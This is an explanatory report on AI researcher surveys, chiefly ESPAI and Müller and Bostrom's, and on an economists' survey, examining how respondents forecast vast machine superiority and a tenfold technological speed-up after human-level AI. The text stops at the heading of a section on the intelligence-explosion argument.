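# What AI researchers expect to happen after human-level machine intelligence: the survey evidence

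## What AI researchers were asked, and in which surveys

Since 2016, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a series of large surveys, has asked AI researchers to suppose that human-level artificial intelligence exists and to say what would happen next. Katja Grace leads the series at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In the 2023 edition, the latest with published results, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would become vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of reaching human level, and a 60% chance that they would do so within thirty years.

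ESPAI has two other questions about the same period as this *superiority question*. The *speed-up question* is whether improvement in technology as a whole would become dramatically faster worldwide, for example by a factor of ten. For the *argument question*, respondents read a short argument that AI will speed up its own development and say how likely they think it is to be broadly correct.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of companies that build AI signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signers say that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this would accelerate progress.

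### Human-level AI as the surveys define it

People mean different things by "human-level AI", so the questionnaires use a defined term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). HLMI exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore any aspect of a task where being human is itself the advantage, such as being acceptable as a jury member, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". HLMI therefore arrives when somebody could build such machines, even if hospitals go on employing human surgeons for decades out of habit or because the law requires it.

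This definition is demanding. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues adapted the term from an earlier survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), as they explain in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first edition. In the earlier survey, a machine qualified if it could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. ESPAI changed "most professions" to every task and added a cost requirement, so its questions about what happens afterward start from a later point. By the time machines beat people at the last task, they will presumably have been well ahead at many others for years, and may already have made part of the progress toward vast superiority.

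Some respondents were instead asked about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Like the HLMI definition, this one considers only feasibility. In all three published editions, the date by which respondents gave FAOL a 50% chance was more than sixty years later than the date for HLMI, even though the two milestones are nearly the same as defined, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

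In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2022 and 2023 editions, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues say they do not know what caused the gap, but they point to two differences in presentation. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the FAOL question came after several others about particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon. The gap suggests that some respondents picture HLMI as weaker than its definition and unable to do many jobs. The superiority and speed-up questions both start from HLMI, so the same vagueness affects their answers.

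### Intelligence explosion and takeoff

The idea behind these questions goes back at least to the mid-1960s, when the British mathematician I. J. Good set it out in an essay on the first "ultraintelligent" machine. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than any person at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. He called the result an intelligence explosion. The 2017 ESPAI paper cites this essay and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for the view that AI would quickly go from HLMI to being vastly better than humans at every task.

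An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that progress becomes far faster within a short time. Whether this happens depends on how long each round of improvement takes. Suppose AI does all the work, and the first doubling of its ability takes a year. If every later doubling takes half as long as the one before, any number of doublings could in theory fit inside two years, which would be an explosion. If every doubling instead takes twice as long as the one before, because the easy improvements are gone, the fourth alone takes eight years and there is no explosion.

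Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond human ability, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it lasts. An intelligence explosion is one mechanism that could produce a takeoff, but thirty years of ordinary research could also produce one. Of ESPAI's three questions, the superiority question comes closest to asking directly about the speed of takeoff. The argument question is about the explosion mechanism, and the speed-up question is about how machine intelligence would affect technology in general.

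### The published editions, and the missing one

All three published editions drew on authors at leading publication venues for AI research, and their questions were nearly identical.

| Edition | Dates | Researchers invited | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | May 3 to June 28 | Authors at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences (1,634 contacted) | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | June 12 to August 3 | A random half of authors at the 2021 NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML conferences | 738 | 17% |
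| 2023 | October 11 to 24 | Authors at six venues in 2022 (20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked) | 2,778 | 15% |

The 2023 edition added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). Respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave answers very similar to those of the full sample, which suggests that the additions did not spoil comparisons with earlier years.

With a response rate of 15%, the people who replied could differ considerably from those who didn't. Grace and her co-authors tried to limit this by paying $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes, and by describing the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress. In 2023 they also looked up public information on samples of respondents and non-respondents. Researchers working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, a gap that matters because much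 of the frontier work happens inside companies. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. People with a special interest in the subject did not dominate the sample, as only 7.6% said they had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI would arrive. Grace and her co-authors stress that the respondents are experts in AI research and not in forecasting.

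A fourth edition went out in 2024. In October 2025, Grace described the results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, but they still appear to be unpublished. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, doesn't include a 2024 ESPAI in its list of major expert surveys. The newest ESPAI answers available are therefore more than three years old, and the field has changed a great deal since.

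Newer surveys of AI researchers exist outside the ESPAI series. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported one in November 2026 in which more than half of respondents favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That result is about what researchers want done, while ESPAI's questions on the period after HLMI are about what they expect.

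### One question per respondent

To keep the questionnaire short, the ESPAI team put most questions to a random fraction of respondents. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that 282 people answered the superiority question, 298 the speed-up question and 299 the argument question. Each of them received only one of the three, chosen at random, so the groups total 879 people, a little under a third of the 2,778 respondents.

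These counts are small by design. Critics have sometimes taken them as a sign that respondents skipped questions they disliked, but AI Impacts reports that people answered on average 96% of the ordinary questions they saw. Groups of this size are still large enough to be useful. With about 290 answers, the usual 95% margin of error on a share near one half is roughly six percentage points either way. That margin covers only chance variation from random selection, not any difference between the respondents and the 85% of invited researchers who never took part.

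This design makes it impossible to tell whether the researchers who find the argument for an intelligence explosion convincing also expect a tenfold speed-up within two years, because nobody answered both questions. Readers can only compare one group's answers with another's. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a gap between their answers that is too large for chance must come from what the questions asked and how they were worded.

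### Forecasts that start from an assumption

The superiority and speed-up questions both begin, "Assume that HLMI will exist at some point." Respondents then give one probability that the change will happen within two years of HLMI's arrival and another that it will happen within 30 years. Their answers are conditional on HLMI arriving, so a researcher who expects it in 2035, one who expects it in 2100 and one who thinks it will never exist can all answer 10%.

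A conditional answer is easy to misread as a plain prediction. If a researcher gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, which was the combined forecast in 2023, and a 10% chance of vast superiority within two years of HLMI, the implied chance of both is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. This calculation assumes that the 10% chance is the same whenever HLMI arrives.

Researchers' answers to these questions can depend on when they expect HLMI, though they don't have to. Someone might think that early HLMI would come from methods that are still improving quickly, with many easy gains left, and that late HLMI would come after a long period of slow progress. Suppose this person sees a 20% chance of vast superiority within two years of HLMI if HLMI arrives before 2040, and a 5% chance if it arrives later. If they think HLMI has a one-third chance of arriving before 2040, their answer to the survey question is the weighted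 average, ⅓ × 20% + ⅔ × 5% = 10%. If they raise that one-third to two-thirds, their answer rises to 15%, even though they haven't changed their mind about what would follow HLMI in either case.

The form of the questions may also have skewed the answers. Respondents gave a probability for a fixed number of years, rather than the number of years needed to reach a fixed probability. In 2023, Grace and colleagues tried both forms when asking about the date of HLMI itself. Respondents given fixed years expected a 50% chance of HLMI within 34 years, while those given fixed probabilities expected it within 17. The superiority and speed-up questions used only fixed years. If the same tendency applies to them, fixed probabilities would have produced forecasts of faster change after HLMI.

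The argument question presents an argument that starts from the condition that AI systems do "nearly all research and development", and it does not tell respondents to assume HLMI. AI could meet that condition before HLMI, because research and development is only part of the work people do. Respondents judge whether the conclusion follows, so they can find the argument convincing while doubting that AI will ever do nearly all research.

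## How soon machines would be vastly better than humans

Before ESPAI, Müller and Bostrom asked experts how soon machines would greatly surpass people after reaching human level. Between November 2012 and May 2013 they invited 549 people to fill in a short online questionnaire, and 170 responded. ESPAI's superiority question is very similar to theirs, but it uses a different starting point and a different standard for machines to meet.

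### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom chose groups with quite different views of AI. Participants in a 2011 Thessaloniki conference on the philosophy and theory of AI were mostly theorists and were often critical of large claims about easy progress. Participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in December 2012 believed the field should return to building machines with general abilities, and most did technical work. Müller and Bostrom also wrote to the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which accepts only published AI researchers, and to the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, who were older and more senior than the average academic.

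Respondents were to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, in the survey's weaker sense of matching a typical human in most professions. They then gave the chance that, within 2 years and within 30 years, there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". (The online form had "any human" where the paper has "every human".)

| Group | Invited | Responses | Median within 2 years | Median within 30 years |
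|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 88 | 43 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for AI | about 250 | 26 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 10% | 75% |

The means, which Müller and Bostrom give only for the whole sample, are 19% within two years and 62% within thirty. The two-year mean is almost twice the median of 10% because a minority gave much higher answers. The thirty-year mean is below the median, so the outlying answers there were mostly low. The thirty-year answers had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, compared with about 29 for an even spread from 0% to 100%, so many people must have answered near 0% or 100%.

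The overall thirty-year median of 75% is high largely because of the AGI conference participants, who supplied 72 of the 170 responses and had a median of 90%. No other group's median was above 60%. If Müller and Bostrom had invited fewer AGI participants and more Greek researchers, the overall median would probably have been lower, even if nobody's views had changed. They write in their abstract that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI. This describes the AGI participants well, but at least half of the most-cited authors who replied put the chance at 50% or less.

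People who considered the subject misguided may also have stayed away. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, refused to respond to what he called "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 of the non-respondents by personal email and got three more answers. They compared these with the earlier answers only on when HLMI would arrive, so we can't infer from the comparison what non-respondents expected to happen afterward.

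### The ESPAI question and its answers

AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* reproduces the first ESPAI questionnaire. Respondents saw the definition of HLMI again, then estimated the percentage chance that there would be machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions" (explained as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper") within two years of HLMI and within thirty years. The questionnaires for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and the 2023 edition use the same wording.

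| Edition | Median within 2 years (answers) | Median within 30 years (answers) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 10% (213) | 50% (214) |
| 2022 | 10% (371) | 60% (371) |
| 2023 | 10% (281) | 60% (282) |

These figures come from the January 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues. One sentence in it mistakenly gives the periods as "2 and 20 years". The second period is 30 years in all three questionnaires and in the preprint's own table, and Grace and colleagues corrected the sentence in the version they published in October 2025.

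A two-year median of 10% means that at least half of the respondents gave vast superiority within two years a chance of 10% or less, and at least half gave it 10% or more. It does not mean that one researcher in ten expects this, and the share who thought it more likely than not can't be calculated from the median.

Answers varied widely around the median. Grace and colleagues report that in 2016 the median two-year answer was 10%, with a quarter of answers at 1% or lower and a quarter at 25% or higher. The paper doesn't give a mean, but these quartiles imply that it was between 9% and 34%. It would be (0 + 1 + 10 + 25) ÷ 4 = 9% if every answer were at the bottom of its quarter, and (1 + 10 + 25 + 100) ÷ 4 = 34% if every answer were at the top. Müller and Bostrom's mean of 19% falls inside that range. For 2023, Grace and colleagues show the spread in a chart and give only the medians as numbers.

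In the first two editions, some people also answered more than one of the three questions about the period after HLMI, whereas in 2023 each person received only one. In 2016, 352 respondents gave about 670 answers to those questions, so many must have answered at least two. Someone who had just estimated the chance of a tenfold speed-up in technology may have adjusted their answer about vast superiority to be consistent with that estimate.

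Grace and colleagues write that the 2016 respondents saw explosive progress in AI after HLMI as "possible but improbable". That is a reasonable summary of the two-year answers, if becoming vastly better than humans within two years would require explosive progress. It doesn't describe the thirty-year answers, where the median probability was 50%.

### Vastly more capable or vastly cheaper

HLMI requires machines to be both better and cheaper than human workers. The parenthesis in the ESPAI question uses "or" instead, so machines count as vastly better if they have a huge lead in either respect.

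Suppose that when HLMI arrives, an AI accountant does very slightly better work than a good human accountant and costs $45 an hour, while the human costs $50. Over the next two years its work gets no better, but better chips and more efficient software cut its cost to 5 cents an hour, a thousandth of the human's. If the same happened in every other profession, the superiority question's condition would hold, even though no machine did any job noticeably better than a good human.

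Labor that cheap would change the world economy, since a company could run a thousand AI accountants for the price of one person. But cheap labor isn't what people usually mean by superintelligence. Müller and Bostrom quote Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest", and the definition does not mention cost. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) nevertheless presents the answers under the heading "Probability of superintelligence", although the question did not use that word.

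Low running costs could make AI more capable to some extent, by allowing many copies to work together. A thousand competent researchers can solve problems that one can't, and AI copies might coordinate better than people do. But people already work in organizations of many thousands, so a large number of merely competent machines would not necessarily surpass what humans achieve together.

If respondents took the parenthesis literally, their answers are upper limits on the chance they gave to vastly more capable machines. For example, someone might see a 40% chance that machines will be vastly more capable at all professions within thirty years, a 50% chance that they will be vastly cheaper, and a 30% chance of both. That person should answer 40% + 50% − 30% = 60%, which is the median in the last two editions. Someone else could also answer 60% while seeing only a 10% chance of vastly more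 capable machines. The median chance respondents gave to vastly more capable machines therefore can't be higher than the median answer, but it could be much lower.

How much the cost condition matters depends on how fast costs fall. In a separate question in 2016, AI Impacts told respondents that computing hardware had become 20 times cheaper over the previous ten years. If this trend continued after HLMI and hardware were the only cost of running the machines, they would become about 1.8 times cheaper to run in two years and 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 times cheaper in thirty, even with no further progress in AI.

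On these assumptions, anyone who expected the trend to last should have given a thirty-year answer close to 100%, but the 2016 median was 50%. Perhaps many respondents doubted that hardware would keep getting cheaper at that rate, or had in mind costs that don't fall with chip prices, such as the cost of a robot's body. Others may have largely ignored the parenthesis and answered about capability alone. The published medians are consistent with any of these explanations.

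The question also does not specify how large a lead counts as "vastly" better, whereas the speed-up question gives a factor of ten as an example. At the hardware trend above, costs fall tenfold in about eight years and a thousandfold in about 23, so both would happen within thirty years and neither within two. For costs to fall tenfold in two years, they would have to drop by a factor of a little over three each year, and a thousandfold fall would require a factor of more than thirty. A researcher who expects costs to fall fivefold a year could therefore give a high or a low two-year answer, depending on whether they would call a tenfold lead vast or only a thousandfold one.

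Müller and Bostrom's question is open to a similar objection. They did not define "greatly surpasses", and some respondents may have thought that a machine that did everything people do at twice the speed would qualify. By that standard, AI could greatly surpass humans within two years through faster hardware alone. Suppose the first HLMI were a brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a human brain running on a computer, and that it initially thought at the speed of a person. If hardware kept improving at about the rate above, the same budget would run it at nearly twice that speed two years later.

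When Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, 46% of the AGI participants included whole brain emulation, and none of the most-cited authors did. The AGI participants also gave the highest median probability that machines would greatly surpass humans within two years of HLMI. However, Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the predictions they made later in the survey, which is evidence that emulation doesn't explain the difference.

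ESPAI's wording more clearly excludes a machine that is only twice as fast, because few people would call a factor of two vast. But it includes an AI accountant that costs 5 cents an hour, which would not greatly surpass any human's performance in the ordinary sense of "performance".

### Better at all professions

The ESPAI question is also demanding because it covers "all professions". Machines could be vastly better than people at medicine, law and AI research, but the condition would not hold if they were only slightly better and slightly cheaper at plumbing. The answer therefore depends on the profession in which machines improve most slowly.

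This makes a low two-year answer ambiguous. One researcher might answer 5% despite expecting AI systems to transform AI research within months of HLMI and software to take off extremely fast, because robots would still take time to design, test and manufacture. Another might answer 5% because they expect AI research itself to slow down. The two give the same answer to the superiority question even though they disagree about how fast AI research would move, which is central to whether an intelligence explosion happens.

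The energy needed for physical work also limits how much the cost condition can help. Suppose a robot plumber uses half a kilowatt of power and electricity costs 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. Its electricity would cost 6 cents an hour, so even if its body and computing were free, it could be at most about 670 times cheaper than a plumber who costs $40 an hour. Real robots would fall well short of that limit because they also wear out and need parts. A robot could still be "vastly cheaper" if that means ten times cheaper, but if it means a thousand times, the robot would have to qualify on capability instead, or energy would have to become cheaper too.

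On the other hand, some jobs leave little room for greater capability. A good truck driver already delivers almost every load on time and undamaged. A machine could have fewer accidents and never get tired, but it is hard to say what driving a truck vastly better would mean. In jobs like this, lower cost may be the only vast improvement a machine could offer. Without the words "or vastly cheaper", the condition might be impossible to meet in some professions, and respondents who noticed this would have had to answer close to 0%. Including those words avoids this problem but makes the answers harder to interpret.

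The ESPAI question doesn't specify whether machines must be superior in the same way in every profession. The most natural reading allows a mixture, with machines vastly more capable at medicine and vastly cheaper at driving trucks. The question also doesn't specify which humans the machines must beat. Müller and Bostrom's "every human" includes the best person in each profession, while "better than humans" in the ESPAI question could mean better than the average worker or the best one. Vastly outperforming an average mathematician is much easier than vastly outperforming the best one.

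The two years could also begin before anyone had built HLMI, because respondents had to think of it in terms of feasibility. The superiority question is whether vastly better machine intelligence will exist. If companies needed three years to build enough data centers and robots to produce it, a respondent who applied the feasibility instruction only to HLMI would answer no for the two-year period, while one who applied it to both might answer yes. Either reading is understandable, since the instruction appeared just above the question.

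### Comparing the earlier and later results

The two-year median was 10% in Müller and Bostrom's survey and in every published edition of ESPAI. The thirty-year median was 75% in the earlier survey and 50% in the 2016 ESPAI. The questions covered different stretches of time and the respondents were different people, so these results don't show that experts' views of the first two years stayed the same or that their longer-term expectations fell sharply.

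AI Impacts explains that the ESPAI team changed the definition of HLMI partly because they feared that people had taken the old one to mean a relatively low level of performance. Machines would meet the new definition later, which should raise the answers. But they would also reach the endpoint later, because they must become vastly better than humans at all professions, whereas Müller and Bostrom asked only about most. This should lower the answers, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

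The two periods might not even overlap. Suppose someone expects machines to match typical workers in most professions in 2040 and to greatly surpass every human in most professions by 2050. The same person thinks machines will be unable to do a few awkward physical tasks until 2055, and will be vastly better than humans at all professions in 2065. The advance that Müller and Bostrom asked about would then end five years before the one in the ESPAI question begins. Both advances take ten years, so the person might give the same answers to both surveys while predicting different events.

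The phrase "most professions" was also ambiguous. Müller and Bostrom acknowledge that perhaps they should have specified whether it meant most kinds of profession or the professions that most working people have. A machine that could do a few very common jobs might satisfy the second meaning but fall far short of the first. The phrase appears in both their definition of HLMI and their question about what follows, so the ambiguity affects both the start and the end of the period.

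The difference in samples probably explains much of the gap at thirty years. In the earlier survey, the most-cited authors and the Greek researchers most resemble ESPAI's respondents. Their thirty-year medians of 50% and 55% are close to ESPAI's 50% in 2016. Their two-year medians were both 5%, compared with 10% in ESPAI. However, both groups are small. With only 29 answers from the most-cited authors, the median for a wider group of similar people could easily lie anywhere between the tenth-lowest answer and the tenth-highest.

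The 75% figure should therefore not serve as the start of a trend in researchers' opinions. Comparable groups in the two surveys, though asked different questions, put the chance that machines would be vastly or greatly better than humans at about 5% to 10% within two years and roughly 50% within thirty.

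## Whether technological progress would speed up tenfold

In the speed-up question, respondents estimate how likely it is that the "rate of global technological improvement will dramatically increase" as a result of machine intelligence, first within two years of HLMI and then within thirty. The questionnaire gives "by a factor of ten" as an example of a dramatic increase.

The median answers in 2016 were a 20% chance of the speed-up within two years and an 80% chance within thirty. Grace and colleagues report the same medians for 2022 and for 2023, when 298 people answered. Both medians are higher than the 10% and 60% on the superiority question. Someone whose answers matched the medians would give a 60% chance that the speed-up comes after the second year but within thirty, and a 20% chance that it takes longer or never happens.

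Individual answers varied widely. Grace and colleagues report that in 2016, at least a quarter of respondents put the chance of a dramatic speed-up within two years of human-level machine intelligence at 5% or lower, and at least a quarter put it at 50% or higher.

The papers on the surveys call this the probability of "explosive" technological improvement, but respondents never saw that word. They were asked about progress increasing "dramatically", with a tenfold increase only as an example, so some may have counted a fivefold increase. If all respondents would call a tenfold increase dramatic, their answers are upper limits on the probability they gave to a tenfold increase.

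### Ten times as fast by what measure?

The question does not specify a measure of technological improvement. Economists would probably think first of total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that it grew by just under 1% a year in the United States over the five years to 2025. On this measure, a tenfold speed-up would raise growth from about 1% a year to about 10%, and productivity would double in a little over seven years instead of about 70.

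An engineer might instead measure progress in calendar time, so that a tenfold speed-up means a decade of advances in one year. If the speed-up began in January 2041, by the end of that year laboratories would have the drugs, batteries and chips they would otherwise have had at the end of 2050.

If a technology improves by 1% a year, multiplying its growth rate by ten gives 10% a year, and fitting a decade of progress into one year gives almost the same figure, 10.5%. The two results differ much more for technologies that improve quickly. The 2016 questionnaire put the fall in hardware prices at a factor of 20 over ten years, or about 35% more computing per dollar each year. Ten times that growth rate is 350% a year, so a dollar would buy 4.5 times as much computing after one year and 20 times as much after two. If a decade of progress took one year instead, a dollar would buy 20 times as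 much after one year and 400 times as much after two.

A bigger difference is that productivity depends on the technology people use, and laboratories can make a decade of advances that nobody uses yet. Suppose each year's inventions eventually add 1% to productivity, but the gain arrives in equal parts over twenty years as firms adopt them. In a normal year, the inventions from each of the latest twenty years add 0.05%, so productivity grows by 1%. If the flow of inventions then rose tenfold overnight, productivity would grow by only 1.45% in the first year and 1.9% in the second, and growth wouldn't reach 10% until the twentieth year.

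Two researchers who both expect discovery to speed up at once and its effects to take decades could give opposite answers about the first two years if one is thinking of inventions and the other of productivity. The first would say that the speed-up had already happened, and the second that productivity growth had not even doubled. They would give the same answer about thirty years. Some of the rise in the medians, from 20% for two years to 80% for thirty, may therefore come from people with this expectation.

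The starting rate is also unclear. It could be today's rate or the rate when HLMI arrives, and AI may well speed up technological progress in between. If AI had tripled the rate by then, reaching ten times today's rate would take only a further factor of 3.3, but reaching ten times the rate at HLMI would mean thirty times today's.

It is also unclear how to average across fields. If computing accounts for a tenth of all technological improvement and speeds up a hundredfold while other fields continue at their old pace, the overall rate becomes 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 = 10.9 times what it was. Some respondents would surely not call that a global speed-up, since farming, construction and medicine would advance no faster than before.

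### Many cheap copies of ordinary researchers

Technological progress could speed up a great deal even if no machine were vastly better than a good scientist. Once a company has one AI system that can do research, it can run as many copies as it has computers for. Suppose ten million people work in research today, and an AI researcher of ordinary human ability costs a tenth as much as a person. The same budget would then pay for a hundred million AI researchers. Machines might still not meet the superiority question's condition, for example if they were only slightly better and cheaper than people at plumbing.

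Ten times as many researchers might not make ten times as many discoveries, because some would duplicate each other's work and others would work on less promising problems. If the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the number of researchers, ten times as many researchers would make discoveries about 3.2 times as fast, and a tenfold speed-up would require a hundred times as many researchers.

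The speed-up could also fade. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a type of growth model in which new ideas become harder to find as technology advances. In such models, a one-time increase in research raises the long-run level of technology but not its long-run growth rate.

Suppose, for example, that each time the level of technology doubles, a further 1% improvement takes eight times as much research. Having ten times as many researchers would at first raise technological growth from 1% a year to 10%. If their number then stayed the same, growth would fall to 2.5% after ten years and return to 1% after thirty, when technology would be a little over twice as advanced as at the start. Someone who expected this could reasonably answer close to 100% for both periods, because the rate would have increased tenfold within two years. Another person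 with the same forecast might answer close to 0%, because they don't count a brief burst as a change in the rate of progress.

The number of AIs doing research would probably grow, however, because companies could buy more chips and better technology would make each copy cheaper to run. The main uncertainty in any forecast of a lasting speed-up is whether this growth would outpace the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

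### Experiments, construction, regulation and adoption

Machines could also be vastly better than people at everything without technology as a whole advancing ten times as fast, because much of the time it takes to develop a technology goes into things other than thinking. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, four for design and laboratory work and six for trials in patients. An AI that did the design and laboratory work in a day would cut the total to about six years, which is less than twice as fast.

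But a long wait for each drug does not by itself limit how many arrive per year. If hospitals could run ten times as many trials at once, ten times as many drugs would come out each year after the first six years. Waiting times, including the wait for companies to build enough data centers once HLMI is feasible, are therefore a strong reason to think a tenfold speedup is unlikely within two years of HLMI, but a weaker reason to think it is unlikely within thirty. Shortages could last longer, because trials need patients and factories need land, power and permits, and better designs would not make these ten times as plentiful.

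Regulation can add both kinds of delay. An agency that takes a year to review an application delays the first results by a year. If it has staff for only fifty applications a year, it also limits the rate of later results until it hires more people or uses AI itself. Vastly superior machines might find ways around some of these obstacles, for example by simulating a trial accurately enough to make most of it unnecessary. We don't know how many obstacles they could get around.

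In a paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, Korinek and colleagues estimate how much physical work could hold research back. They present three scenarios for the US economy up to 2030, without assigning probabilities to them. In the most extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year, but the extra ideas from automating research raise labor productivity by well under 1% in total. Researchers in the model still have to do physical tasks, which AI doesn't speed up, and a large increase in cognitive work can only partly make up for this.

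This result applies more to the years before HLMI than to the world after it. HLMI could do every task, including laboratory work, so the physical tasks that limit research in the model would no longer need people. Experiments would still take time, for example while cells grow or materials wear out. Korinek and colleagues also leave out some of the feedback between research and automation, and say their estimate of the effect on innovation is probably too low.

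### The economists' survey and its rapid scenario

Karger and colleagues surveyed economists between October 2025 and February 2026. The National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organization, published the results as working paper 35046. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the US public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the 4,866 experts invited completed it. The economists who completed it were younger, more often based in Europe and less cited than those invited, so Karger and colleagues weighted their answers by experience and continent.

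Everyone forecast the US economy first without assuming any scenario, and then under each of three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance software engineer, writes books good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. AI researchers finish work in months or days that used to take years. Like HLMI, the scenario is defined by what AI can do at a reasonable cost, not by how widely people use it. It is a little less demanding than HLMI because it doesn't cover every task.

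The scenario first appeared in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025 with more than 300 experts. The institute initially reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. Readers pointed out that panelists had predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the world at that time, not the probability of each scenario.

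Two panelists can both expect, on average, 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, yet hold very different beliefs. One might be sure that the share will be 23%, and so see almost no chance that the scenario will be the most popular choice. The other might see a 23% chance that AI advances so fast that everybody chooses it and a 77% chance that nobody does. In late 2025 the institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

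Karger and colleagues asked participants how likely each scenario was to be the one an expert panel chose most often at the end of 2030. On average, the economists gave 14% to rapid progress, 47% to moderate and 39% to slow. These are probabilities that a scenario will be judged the closest of the three, which can happen even if some of its details are wrong.

### Growth in the rapid scenario

For the late 2040s, the median forecasts of annual growth were as follows.

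| Group | GDP, overall forecast | GDP, rapid scenario | TFP, overall forecast | TFP, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| AI industry and policy | 3.0% | 5.3% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| US public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 1.3% | 2.5% |

The economists also expected GDP to grow 3.3% a year from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030 in the rapid scenario. This period ends before the date for which the scenario describes AI's capabilities, so the forecast covers the approach to those capabilities and little of their effects. The forecast for the late 2040s is more useful for comparison with ESPAI, because those years fall 14 to 19 years after that date, within a thirty-year period.

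None of these medians is close to a tenfold speed-up, which would mean TFP growth of about 10% a year or GDP growth of about 24%. The economists' median for TFP growth is about two and a half times the recent rate. They were unsure, but most gave little chance to a tenfold rise in GDP growth. In the rapid scenario, the median economist saw only a one-in-ten chance that annual GDP growth would exceed 7% in the late 2040s.

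For these forecasts, the economists were told to suppose that AI could already compress years of research into months or days. That implies something like a tenfold speed-up in at least some research, yet they expected the economy to grow only about one percentage point faster. Their most common reason was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity noticeably. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, the time needed to build data centers, an aging population and trade wars.

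GDP is a poor measure of technological improvement. It measures the value of what a country produces, which can rise because there are more workers and machines, even if all the machines are old designs. A country that ran a million copies of an existing AI accountant would produce more accounting without inventing anything. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP grows by 15% a year mostly because AI does more of the work, while discovery barely speeds up. Technology can also improve with little effect on GDP, as when a free program replaces one that people used to buy.

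TFP comes closer, since it removes the effect of adding labor and capital. But it still measures technology in use, and both forecasts are for the United States, whereas the ESPAI question is about the whole world. An AI researcher could expect a tenfold increase in the rate of invention and accept the economists' forecast of 2.5% TFP growth without contradiction.

Economists also disagree. At the low end of the range that Karger and colleagues describe, Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth in the near term. At the high end, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu conclude in a review that the odds of explosive economic growth by 2100 are roughly even if AI can broadly replace human labor. These forecasts are for different kinds of AI. Acemoglu's is based on what he considers realistic adoption of systems that can do a limited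 set of tasks, while models that predict explosive growth usually assume that AI automates both production and research.

Karger and colleagues divided the experts' uncertainty and disagreement into parts and found that more came from what highly capable AI would do to the economy than from how soon such AI would exist. Telling everyone to assume HLMI, as the ESPAI questionnaire does, would therefore leave much of the disagreement in place.

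Computer scientists don't forecast tenfold economic growth either. In February 2026, LEAP panelists answered a shortened version of the economists' survey. The 51 computer scientists among them, the group most like ESPAI's respondents, gave a median forecast of 5.5% annual GDP growth for the late 2040s in the rapid scenario, and a quarter of them forecast 10% or more. The median is well above the economists' 3.5%, but only a little over twice the recent rate. Unless ESPAI's respondents expect HLMI to have far larger effects than the AI in the rapid scenario, many who thought a dramatic speed-up likely within thirty years must have been thinking of something other than GDP.

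## Whether researchers accept the argument for an intelligence explosion

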